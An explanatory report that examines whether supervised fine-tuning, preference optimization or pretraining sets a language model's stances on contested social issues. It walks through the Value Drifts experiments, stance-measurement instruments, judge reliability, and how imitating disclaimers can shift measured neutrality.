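# Whether supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization sets a language model's stances on contested social values

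## The training stages and the question about them

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that went through several further rounds of training so that they answer questions instead of only continuing a passage. People ask them about issues on which societies disagree, such as whether to restrict immigration or whether abortion should be legal. Their answers often lean one way, and the lean can persist across many wordings of the same question.

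Developers often don't intend that lean. It comes from training, which happens in stages, each with its own data and method. Researchers have given conflicting answers about which stage contributes most.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token at each position in a huge body of writing, much of it from the web, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed on 100 billion tokens selected more carefully, and then a shorter stage on long documents.

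The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, imagines asking one for the capital of France. It may well continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, because lists of quiz questions look like that. A base model could continue a question about immigration with a newspaper column, a forum quarrel or the next item of a survey.

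Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer prompts. Developers write, collect or generate prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. By Lambert's account, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, but the data differ, and developers usually compute the objective only on the answers, so the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions.

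Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give the SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Written out for a single example, it is a sum with one term for each token of the answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \cdots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

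Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of its example answer. Each $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to one of those tokens given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls, so a token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the average of this sum over the examples in the dataset.

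Xie and colleagues point out that this target is rigid. At every position, whether the token is a comma or a word that carries an opinion, the loss is lowest when the model gives full probability to the token in the example and none to any alternative, however reasonable. In an invented case, the prompt is "Should we stop immigration?", the example answer begins with "No", and the model currently gives 40 percent to "No", 20 percent to "Yes" and 40 percent to "There", as in "There are arguments on both sides". The gradient for each token's raw score is the model's probability minus the target, which is −0.6 for "No", +0.2 for "Yes" and +0.4 for "There". Training moves each score against its gradient, so "No" rises and the other two fall. The even-handed "There" falls faster than "Yes", though nobody had judged it to be a bad answer.

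When similar prompts in a dataset have different example answers, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. A dataset whose answers mostly take one side should therefore teach the model to favor that side, whether or not anyone compiled it with politics in mind. The loss formula can't be used to determine how far this effect spreads to questions outside the dataset.

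Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The older method uses these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then writes new answers and is trained toward the high-scoring ones, commonly with an algorithm called PPO. A newer method, DPO, skips the reward model and directly makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. SimPO is a variant of the same idea. Both PPO and DPO also discourage the model from moving far from a frozen reference model, which is usually a copy of the model after SFT. This is one reason to expect stances from SFT to survive preference optimization.

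According to Lambert, SFT trains a model token by token toward one particular answer, whereas preference training compares whole answers and also provides examples of what to avoid. He describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is true of the data, it matters for a model's stances, because choosing between two answers that take the same side on immigration and differ only in tone teaches the model almost nothing about immigration.

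Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, such as adding up the primes below 20, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct (77) and 0 if it is not. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that did better than the rest. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts for this stage, though Lambert reports that developers' use of computing power for such training has since grown dramatically. Contested questions such as abortion have no answer key, so this stage does not grade stances directly, though it could still shift them as a side effect.

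Real pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a second, larger round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. Some 2026 pipelines train several specialist models and distil them into one. Olmo 3's midtraining, nominally part of making the base model, already includes instruction data. A claim that SFT sets a model's stances therefore needs to specify which SFT stage it means and what training the model had already received.

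### Stances, values and the questions that reveal them

In this report, a stance is the position an answer takes on a topic: support, neutral or oppose. A value is more general and might lie behind a stance. *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a write-up of research on Olmo 3, defines values as the normative considerations that influence a model's response to a subjective question. Answers can share a stance but draw on different values. One might oppose a halt to immigration by citing compassion for refugees, and another by citing employers' need for workers. The same value can also lead to different stances, as when concern for the poor leads one writer to favour open borders and another to worry about the wages of the lowest paid.

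A study of a language model's stances has to use value-laden questions, or it will mostly measure what the model knows. "Should we stop immigration?" is value-laden because two people could agree on every relevant statistic and still answer it differently. "What is the immigration rate?" is factual, and someone can answer it accurately or inaccurately without taking a side. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a writer answering a factual question like "Does immigration lower wages?" can still favor a position by selecting evidence.

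### Three claims in one sentence

The main source for the view that SFT sets stances is *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, which appeared in October 2025 and then in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026. Most earlier work had tested finished models, but Bhatia and colleagues trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on popular public datasets and tracked the stances in their answers during training. They use "expressed value" to mean a model's average distribution of stances on a topic.

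A short summary of the paper would be that SFT establishes a model's values and preference optimization rarely changes them. At least three claims can hide in that sentence:

1. SFT produces most of the change in stance that occurs during post-training.
2. Preference optimization with ordinary data leaves that change in place.
3. Preference optimization cannot change stances.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning mostly sets a model's stances and that training on ordinary preference data then leaves them in place. They also hold that preference optimization can change stances. When they built preference pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, some of the algorithms shifted the model's stances.

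The claims need different evidence. Showing that SFT produces most of the change requires measuring stances before and after each stage. That alone would not show that the change lasts, since a later stage could have a smaller effect and still undo much of it. Showing that ordinary preference data leave stances alone requires training on datasets people really use, and the finding applies to other datasets only to the extent that they resemble those tested. The claim that preference optimization cannot shift stances is much stronger, and a single successful shift would refute it. It is also the claim a developer would most regret believing, because it implies that nobody needs to check preference data for political content.

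### Rival answers

An older view is that preference training plays the main role in setting a model's stances. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2022 finding that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can make a model's political views more extreme than those of the original model. *ZYN* (2023) provides more direct evidence, using PPO to train GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small base model with no clear opinion on gun ownership. The reward came from a second model's answer to the question "Is the AI against guns?" The probability that the trained model's responses were against gun ownership rose from about 0.5 to 0.72 when "yes" was rewarded and fell to 0.14 when "no" was rewarded. This is good evidence that reward-based training can set a stance, but weak evidence that it ordinarily does, because the reward depended only on the stance and the model had not gone through SFT first.

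Recent work on Olmo 3 is harder to dismiss because it concerns a real training pipeline. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. But their measure covers broad values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "goal orientation", and in many models it largely tracks how often the model refuses requests. A model can become more willing to answer without changing its position on an issue such as immigration.

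Another answer is that pretraining sets a model's stances before post-training begins. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that politically engaged documents make up an average of 5.4 percent of the pretraining datasets it examined and 2.46 percent of the post-training ones, with about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one across the datasets. Pretraining could also affect preference training indirectly, through the reward models used to score responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma and traces differences in their value biases to the base models. The biases appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the data.

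Lambert uses the term "elicitation view" for the theory that post-training mostly draws out what a base model already contains. He thinks it is wrong in its strongest form, which holds that post-training teaches little beyond format, and that it fits light post-training better than the heavy kind now common at the leading laboratories. The elicitation view may still be compatible with SFT setting a model's stances. A base model trained on every side of the abortion debate can produce all of them, and SFT might then determine which one the assistant gives.

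Finally, the data may matter more than the stage. SFT data and preference data usually differ in content as well as in how training uses them, so comparing the two stages doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100 percent of the data. They then trained base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. On questions that the training data covered, every sequence produced a model more lopsided than its data. The data determined which group's answers the model favored, while the choice of sequence affected how much the model exaggerated the imbalance.

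### What depends on the answer

The answer determines which checkpoints an auditor should test and which datasets to read. If SFT sets a model's stances, reviewing only the preference data will miss the source, and if pretraining sets them, even a full review of post-training may miss it. Auditors often have little choice, because most developers who publish a model's weights release the final checkpoint without the data and intermediate checkpoints that come with Olmo 3.

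The training method also affects how easily a model's stance can be changed. Liu and colleagues started from eleven versions of one model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought every version back to about equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started, and the extreme ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to shift.

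Work on safety has reached a similar practical conclusion. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and found that the resulting models scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. The team now plans to intervene at SFT but cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families. Its tests did not cover political stances. However, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that the obvious remedy, deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait, frequently works surprisingly poorly.

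## How a model's stance is measured at a checkpoint

Researchers have to measure a language model's stance on an issue such as immigration through its answers, because no parameter inside the model stores that stance. They ask each checkpoint the same questions and score the answers, and their choice of questions and scoring method can affect the result. Bhatia and colleagues ask open questions and have a second model judge the answers. Other researchers have used survey questions, statements from election questionnaires and queries that force a trade-off between two values.

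### From 550 questions to a score for each topic

The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. Some were statements and many were purely factual, so Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rephrase the prompts as questions. They then grouped the questions by meaning into 22 clusters and kept the 11 that clearly involved a range of values: abortion, climate change, elections, economic and social policy, work, religion, family, the death penalty, immigration, racism, and gender and LGBTQ+ identity. GPT-4o removed questions that did not raise a value-based issue with several perspectives. The researchers randomly drew 50 questions from each topic to make the 550-question test set, V-PRISM.

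Each checkpoint answers every question five times at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which lets the wording, and sometimes the position, vary between answers. Each answer is limited to 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. If a model sets out both sides at length before choosing one, the limit could cut off its choice, and the judge would see only the even-handed part.

GPT-4o then receives the question, the answer and the name of the topic, and classifies the answer as support, neutral or oppose. The label describes the answer's stance toward the topic, whatever the question's wording. "Yes, we should stop all immigration" agrees with the question but opposes immigration. Bhatia and colleagues keep the probabilities that GPT-4o gives to the three labels, rescaled to add up to 1, and average them over the five answers and then over the 50 questions. The result is their estimate of the model's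 expressed value on the topic:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p(s \mid x, y_i, T)$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $s$ is one of the three stances, $x$ runs over the topic's questions, and $y_1$ to $y_5$ are the answers of the model with parameters $\theta$.

In an invented example, a base model answers "Should our country accept more refugees?" five times, and the judge returns these probabilities:

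| Answer | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Suppose the topic has only one other question, with averages of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15. The expressed value on immigration is then 0.40 support, 0.50 neutral and 0.10 oppose. Different sets of answers can produce the same average. A support score of 0.50 could come from a model that clearly supports immigration in half its answers, or from one whose answers are all ambiguous to the judge.

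For each V-PRISM question, Bhatia and colleagues retrieve the training examples close to it in meaning (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the two texts' numerical representations) and use the same judge to classify their stances. They can then compare a model's answers with the data that trained it.

### Drift magnitude and drift time

Drift magnitude is the change in one stance probability between two checkpoints, $t$ and $t'$, which Bhatia and colleagues place at the start and end of a training stage:

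$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time describes how early the change comes. It is the number of training steps before the stance probability enters the 95% confidence interval around its highest or lowest point, divided by the total number of steps in the stage:

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose SFT on the invented model lasts 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100. The neutral probability starts at 0.50, reaches 0.78 at step 100 and 0.84 at step 200, peaks at 0.88 at step 700 and ends at 0.87. The drift magnitude for neutral is 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37. If support ends at 0.10 and oppose at 0.03, their magnitudes are −0.30 and −0.07. The three changes always add up to zero. If the confidence interval around the peak runs from 0.83 to 0.93, the neutral probability first enters it at step 200, so the drift time is 200/1,000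 = 0.2.

Drift magnitude compares only the endpoints, so a stance that rises sharply and then returns to where it began scores zero. Drift time doesn't measure the size of a change. Even a nearly flat line has a highest point, which random variation may place early or late, so a short drift time means little unless the magnitude is large.

Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely drift time can be measured. The batch size and number of examples imply that SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, takes about 6,000 steps. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the shortest nonzero drift time they could observe is about 0.08. They could not distinguish a change completed in 50 steps from one that took 500.

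A change of 0.03 on a single topic is weak evidence that a model's stance has shifted. Each topic has 250 answers per checkpoint, but the five answers to each question are not independent. If scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.35 (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% interval around a topic's average would extend about 0.10 on either side. Asking the same questions at both checkpoints removes only some of this noise from the difference.

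### How reliable the judge is

Two authors checked GPT-4o's classifications of 100 answers and agreed with 92 percent of them. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 96 percent. They also seem to have reviewed its classifications instead of labeling the answers blind, which would be a harder test.

A larger check used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge on 25,000 answers. Its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93.38 percent of cases, and the two models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.89. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probability distributions was 0.07, where zero means the distributions are identical. So the results probably don't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o.

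The results could still depend on a quirk that the two judges share. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had three models from different companies score political answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges agreed closely with one another, yet they gave a deliberately balanced control answer an average of 15.5, mildly to the left. That was a different scoring task, but it shows that judges can agree without having a correct zero point. A constant error matters less for drift magnitude, because it cancels when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's. An error that depends on style would not cancel, and post-training changes style a great deal.

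People also find some topics harder to label than others. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, two annotators labeled the stances of 200 training documents. Their agreement, corrected for chance and with 1 as a perfect score, was 0.89 on environmental protection but 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Accuracy may vary similarly across the 11 V-PRISM topics, and a single figure for all of them would not show it.

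### Three other instruments

OpinionQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, together with the answers that different groups gave. It comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Liu and colleagues, who used only questions that divide two groups, had 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They take the option number to which the model gives the highest score as its answer, and then compute

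$$\text{agreement score} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the answers that match each group's majority. If a model matches Democrats on 120 of the 200 party questions, Republicans on 60 and neither on 20, its score is 120/180, or 0.67. Dropping the answers that match neither group could distort the score, so Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis with those answers in the denominator and reached the same conclusions.

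The agreement score compares a model's answers with the opinions of real people, which V-PRISM cannot do. It also needs no judge. But the model cannot discuss both sides or decline to answer, and a model that gives firmly Democratic answers to half the questions and firmly Republican answers to the rest can score 0.5.

Voting-advice applications are questionnaires that match voters with parties. The study of political content in training data takes 239 statements from such applications in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement appears in six versions, among them a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and the researchers combine each version with 12 different instructions. That makes 72 wordings. The model answers each one 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. The stance on a policy issue such as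 migration or social welfare is an average over the relevant statements:

$$\text{Stance}(p,m) = \frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j}$$

Here $r_{m,j}$ is model $m$'s response to statement $j$, from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), $a_{p,j}$ records whether agreeing with the statement favors or opposes policy $p$, and $J_p$ is the set of relevant statements that the model answered. This design can expose a model that agrees with every statement, because its responses to a statement and its negation should cancel. However, a stance near zero may mean either moderation or inconsistency. V-PRISM, by contrast, asks each question in only one wording, so it can't distinguish a stable position from a habit of agreeing.

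The research on Olmo 3 measured values instead of stances, with 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other without naming them. For every query, Claude 4 Opus had written 14 model responses, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favor. A judge compares Olmo's answer with these and decides which value it favors more. A Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rate chess players, then turns the wins and losses into scores for 265 values. The probability that value $i$ beats value $j$ is

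$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

so a lead of one point in the score $s$ means winning about 73 percent of the time. This instrument can pick up a change in the reasons behind an answer that would leave V-PRISM's scores exactly where they were. It can also find changes on subjects that nobody thought to list as a topic. However, the scores are relative, so one value can fall in the ranking merely because others rose, and they don't reveal which side the model takes on abortion.

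The instruments differ most in how they treat a model that won't answer:

| Instrument | What it scores | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| V-PRISM | Support, neutral and oppose on 11 topics | Counts as neutral |
| OpinionQA | Agreement with one of two groups | Cannot occur |
| Voting-advice statements | Support for eight policies, from −1 to 1 | Drops out as invalid |
| Value rankings | Relative strength of 265 values | Can count in favor of a value |

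The last entry explains why many models' value rankings track how often they refuse. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the responses that favored the value most were refusals. In a second set of queries, built without refusals, many values still changed together.

### Neutral answers and uneven topics

GPT-4o's instructions define a neutral answer as one that neither supports nor opposes the topic or that avoids expressing a stance. "I can't discuss abortion" and a careful account of both sides therefore get the same label, though a user would experience them very differently. If training turned a model that refuses into one that explains both positions, its drift magnitude would be zero. This matters for the results because refusals make up most of the neutral material that Bhatia and colleagues examined in WildChat.

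Refusals can be separated from neutral answers. *POW* (2025), an audit of 27 models, asked for essays and handled refusals separately from its five-point scale, which has its own neutral category. But many answers are hard to classify as one or the other. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 responses in which models had failed to pick an option on a political questionnaire. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 of the 100 were refusals, while 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one side. If a model says it can't express an opinion and then argues for higher taxes, its answer fits two of the V-PRISM judge's labels.

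The topic labels cause a separate problem, because they name different kinds of things. "Death penalty" names a policy that one can support or oppose, "progressive economic and social policies" names one side of a dispute, and "racism" names something that almost no assistant will support. "Family and relationship values" is worse, since defenders of traditional marriage and of same-sex marriage could both claim to support it. When Bhatia and colleagues later generated training data, they specified that support on this topic meant supporting inclusive and non-traditional relationships, but the judge's prompt has only the short label.

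Support can therefore be a left-wing or a right-wing position, depending on the topic. In the United States, support for abortion is usually left-wing and support for the death penalty is usually right-wing, so a model that became more supportive of both has not moved left or right. It may just have become more agreeable. Comparing one topic across checkpoints is much safer than averaging all 11 topics.

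### Forced choices and loaded wording

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four options, none of them neutral. When the prompt didn't tell them to choose an option, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. Researchers had commonly dealt with this by telling models they must pick an option. Röttger and colleagues found that the answers then depended on how the prompt forced the choice, and changed again when models gave open-ended responses.

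Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When asked for its view in ten different ways, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, but its overall result stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quadrant under all ten. Those models are now old, but later work has also found a fairly steady general lean alongside unsteady answers to particular questions. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through role-play scenarios that pressed them to take a side. Commitment to a stance rose from 3.08 under direct questioning to 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 5, while no model's overall political score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages.

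*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the fixed-choice Political Compass Test because earlier work found models' leanings to be directionally consistent across questionnaires, and because free text would be impractical for millions of responses. Researchers still disagree about which way forced choice distorts the answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which choices approached randomness after corrections for option order and labels, another in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options, and a third that found the formats fairly consistent.

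The order of the answer options can substantially change a model's measured stance. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original OpinionQA work found that shuffling the options caused only small fluctuations and didn't change the ranking of models. An auditor may be able to ignore option order when comparing which of two models leans further left, but not when measuring how far a model leans.

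Free-text answers avoid the effects of option order, but the question's wording and premises can still influence them. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about contentious issues in matched wordings, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the model's side in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. Answers moved toward the political side associated with the wording. When the paired questions carried opposing premises, such as pressure on public services or contributions to growth, answers differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was particularly strong in free text. Some of that gap may reflect agreement with the premise, since these questions also differed in content.

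V-PRISM's questions contain slanted wording, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", because they began as prompts by ordinary people. Asking identical questions at every checkpoint keeps the slant constant, but training may still change how readily the model goes along with it. The difference between open and closed models suggests that this readiness is not fixed. A model that had learned to defer to the user's wording would show drift without having acquired a new position. Asking each question in two opposed wordings at each checkpoint would reveal this.

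Prompting can also change how a model ranks values. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tried six kinds of prompting on eight models and found that the rankings of large models shifted much more readily than those of small ones.

### Base models that do not answer

Measuring what SFT changes requires a score from before SFT, but base models answer test questions poorly. Liu and colleagues found that the three base models they tested chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions in every set. They concluded that the models had not learned to reply with an option number, so their outputs could not count as value preferences, and excluded base models from the analysis.

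*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger base models often spread their probability almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. This can be consistent with the previous finding. A model that gives four options probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24 is close to indifferent, but a researcher who records only the top option will see it choose the first one every time.

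The voting-advice statements produced a little more signal from base models, though it was generally weak. The base version of Olmo 3 had a statistically significant stance on six of the eight policy issues. Pythia, an older base model, had one on only four and gave many invalid answers.

Bhatia and colleagues score base models by adding the word "Response:" after the question to encourage an answer, then passing the output to the judge. If the model generates a list of further questions instead, the output contains no stance, and the judge should call it neutral. Part of the drift during SFT may therefore come from the model learning to answer at all. Suppose a base model addresses the question 60 percent of the time and supports immigration in half of those answers, for a support score of 0.30. If SFT taught it to answer every time without changing the share of answers that support immigration,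 the score would rise to 0.50, a drift magnitude of 0.20.

Counting a base model's failures to answer as neutral can't explain every change in measured stance. Neutral answers become much more common when Llama 3 trains on WildChat, but if the failures were already counted as neutral, learning to respond should make neutral answers less common. A fourth label for text that does not address the question would show how large the effect is. Comparing two models fine-tuned from the same base on different SFT datasets largely avoids the problem, because both have already learned to answer.

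## What supervised fine-tuning does to stances

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models: Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They trained one copy of each on WildChat and another on Alpaca, two widely used public datasets with very different content.

*WildChat* (2024) is a dataset of a million conversations, collected by giving the public free access to OpenAI's chatbots in return for permission to keep the transcripts. People typed whatever they liked, including political questions. For *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues built a synthetic dataset by prompting text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, with 175 human-written instructions and answers to produce 52,000 more. They wanted to give academic researchers a cheap model that could follow instructions. Neither team was trying to teach a model views on political issues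 such as immigration.

| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Chatbot users | text-davinci-003, from 175 human examples |
| Source of the answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo (about three quarters) and GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
| Training examples | 255,751 | 46,801 |
| Steps in three passes | About 5,994 | About 1,097 |
| Steps between checkpoints | 500 | 100 |

Training updated all of a model's parameters, with the same learning rate and batch size for both datasets. Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not fall, so damage to the models does not explain the changes in stance.

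### The changes on immigration and other topics

On immigration, fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of support by 0.15. Since the changes in the three stance probabilities add up to zero, the probability of opposition must have fallen by about 0.16 with Alpaca.

After fine-tuning, the WildChat copy was 0.37 more neutral than the Alpaca copy. This gap is better evidence than either copy's change from the base model, because both copies started from that model and its failures to answer don't affect the comparison between them. Only fine-tuning can account for the gap. With 50 questions per topic, it is far too large to be noise, but the 0.15 rise in support is less certain.

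The other base models and topics showed the same general pattern. WildChat made models more neutral and Alpaca made them more supportive, with larger changes from WildChat.

SFT on WildChat left Llama-3-3B with a neutral probability of at least 0.86 on abortion, 0.79 on the death penalty, and 0.75 on economic and social policy. These lower bounds come from a later experiment, in which Bhatia and colleagues trained the WildChat model with DPO on answers that took sides. Its neutral probability on abortion fell by 0.86, so it must have started at 0.86 or higher. The other two bounds come from the same reasoning.

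After SFT on WildChat, the model almost never took a side on abortion, but its probability of supporting climate action was at least 0.40. It must have been at least that high, because DPO on data that opposed climate action then lowered it by 0.40. Neutral answers on climate therefore had a probability of at most 0.60 after SFT.

### How early the change came

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as very early. On immigration, they report a drift time of 0.09 for the WildChat model's neutral stance. This corresponds to the first checkpoint after the start, at step 500, since the last regular checkpoint would fall at step 5,500 and 500/5,500 is 0.09. The neutral probability was already near its peak by then.

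The model trained on 64,000 examples in those 500 steps, more than the whole Alpaca training set. Extra checkpoints at steps 10, 50 and 100 would be easy to save and would show how many of those examples the shift required.

The training schedule also accounts for a little of the early movement. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, climbs during the first 3 percent of steps and then declines along a curve toward zero, so the first 500 steps make up 8 percent of the run but about 14 percent of the learning rate summed over all steps. The schedule doesn't explain why the neutral probability had nearly stopped rising with more than 90 percent of the run still to go.

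### Stances in the training data

Models' stances after supervised fine-tuning follow the training data fairly closely. Among the training examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then classified a random sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. If the sample is representative, about 45 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were refusals and about 27 percent were balanced discussions. A model that imitates these examples should learn to refuse more often than it lays out both sides. The models' stance scores can't be used to check this, because the researchers separated refusals from balanced discussions only in the training data.

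Opposition to immigration fell during training on Alpaca. To explain Alpaca's effect, Bhatia and colleagues point to earlier findings that synthetic datasets lean toward agreeable answers. But agreeing with a user is not the same as supporting the topic, since an agreeable model would also say yes to a user who proposed stopping immigration. Agreeableness could still explain the drop if most of the 50 immigration questions invited a favorable answer, but that can't be assumed.

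Task instructions may be a better explanation. The judge labels the prompt and answer together. Suppose the prompt is "Write a short speech in favor of renewable energy" and the answer is such a speech. The judge would label this example as support for climate action, though the answer only follows the instruction. Training on it could make a model more favorable to renewable energy, or just better at writing speeches on request. We can't tell which from a dataset's stance profile.

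The two datasets also differ in almost every other respect. WildChat has more than five times as many examples, its prompts come from real users, and different models wrote its answers. The experiment is convincing evidence that the choice of SFT dataset can change a model's stances, but weaker evidence that the proportion of neutral or supportive examples causes the change. Liu and colleagues deliberately varied a similar proportion in their survey-question datasets, which provide better evidence on this point.

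### Why imitation changes stances

SFT trains a model to reproduce both the form of an answer and the position it takes, even though developers may want the model to learn only to respond helpfully in complete paragraphs. If a training answer to a question about abortion begins "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions", training makes each of those words more probable in that context.

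The opening of an answer matters most because every later token depends on it. After "I don't have personal opinions", a model is unlikely to firmly endorse abortion rights. Changing the probability of a few opening words can therefore change the stance of the whole answer.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose a base model starts 2 percent of its answers on immigration with a disclaimer of this kind. Answers with the disclaimer are neutral 95 percent of the time, and the others are neutral 40 percent of the time. The overall neutral probability is

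$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.40 \approx 0.41$$

Now suppose SFT raises the share of answers with the disclaimer to 60 percent and changes nothing else:

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.73$$

In this example, the neutral probability has risen by 0.32, close to the 0.38 that Bhatia and colleagues measured. When the model does discuss immigration, it takes the same positions as before.

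A model can also carry a habit like this well beyond the questions it was trained on. Users ask chatbots for their favorite color, their opinion of a football club and their views on God, and a chatbot can answer all three with the same disclaimer. A model that learns the disclaimer from thousands of such exchanges may well use it for immigration too, even if few of them mention it. This may be why a dataset with no political purpose can move a model's stances on so many topics at once. It would also fit the speed of the change, since one disclaimer is easier to learn than a separate position on each of 11 topics. But Bhatia and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and some other habit would have to explain the Alpaca results.

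SFT gave Alpaca a trait that no one intended. Taori and colleagues noticed that their model's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and they attributed this to the short answers of text-davinci-003. Brevity might also affect stance, because a two-sentence answer has little room for both sides of an argument.

### Stances inherited from the model that wrote the data

Models that had already been through post-training wrote the answers in both datasets. This complicates the claim that stances come from SFT. Fine-tuning on WildChat may have given Llama 3 a reluctance to take sides that OpenAI had already trained into its chatbots, possibly by preference optimization.

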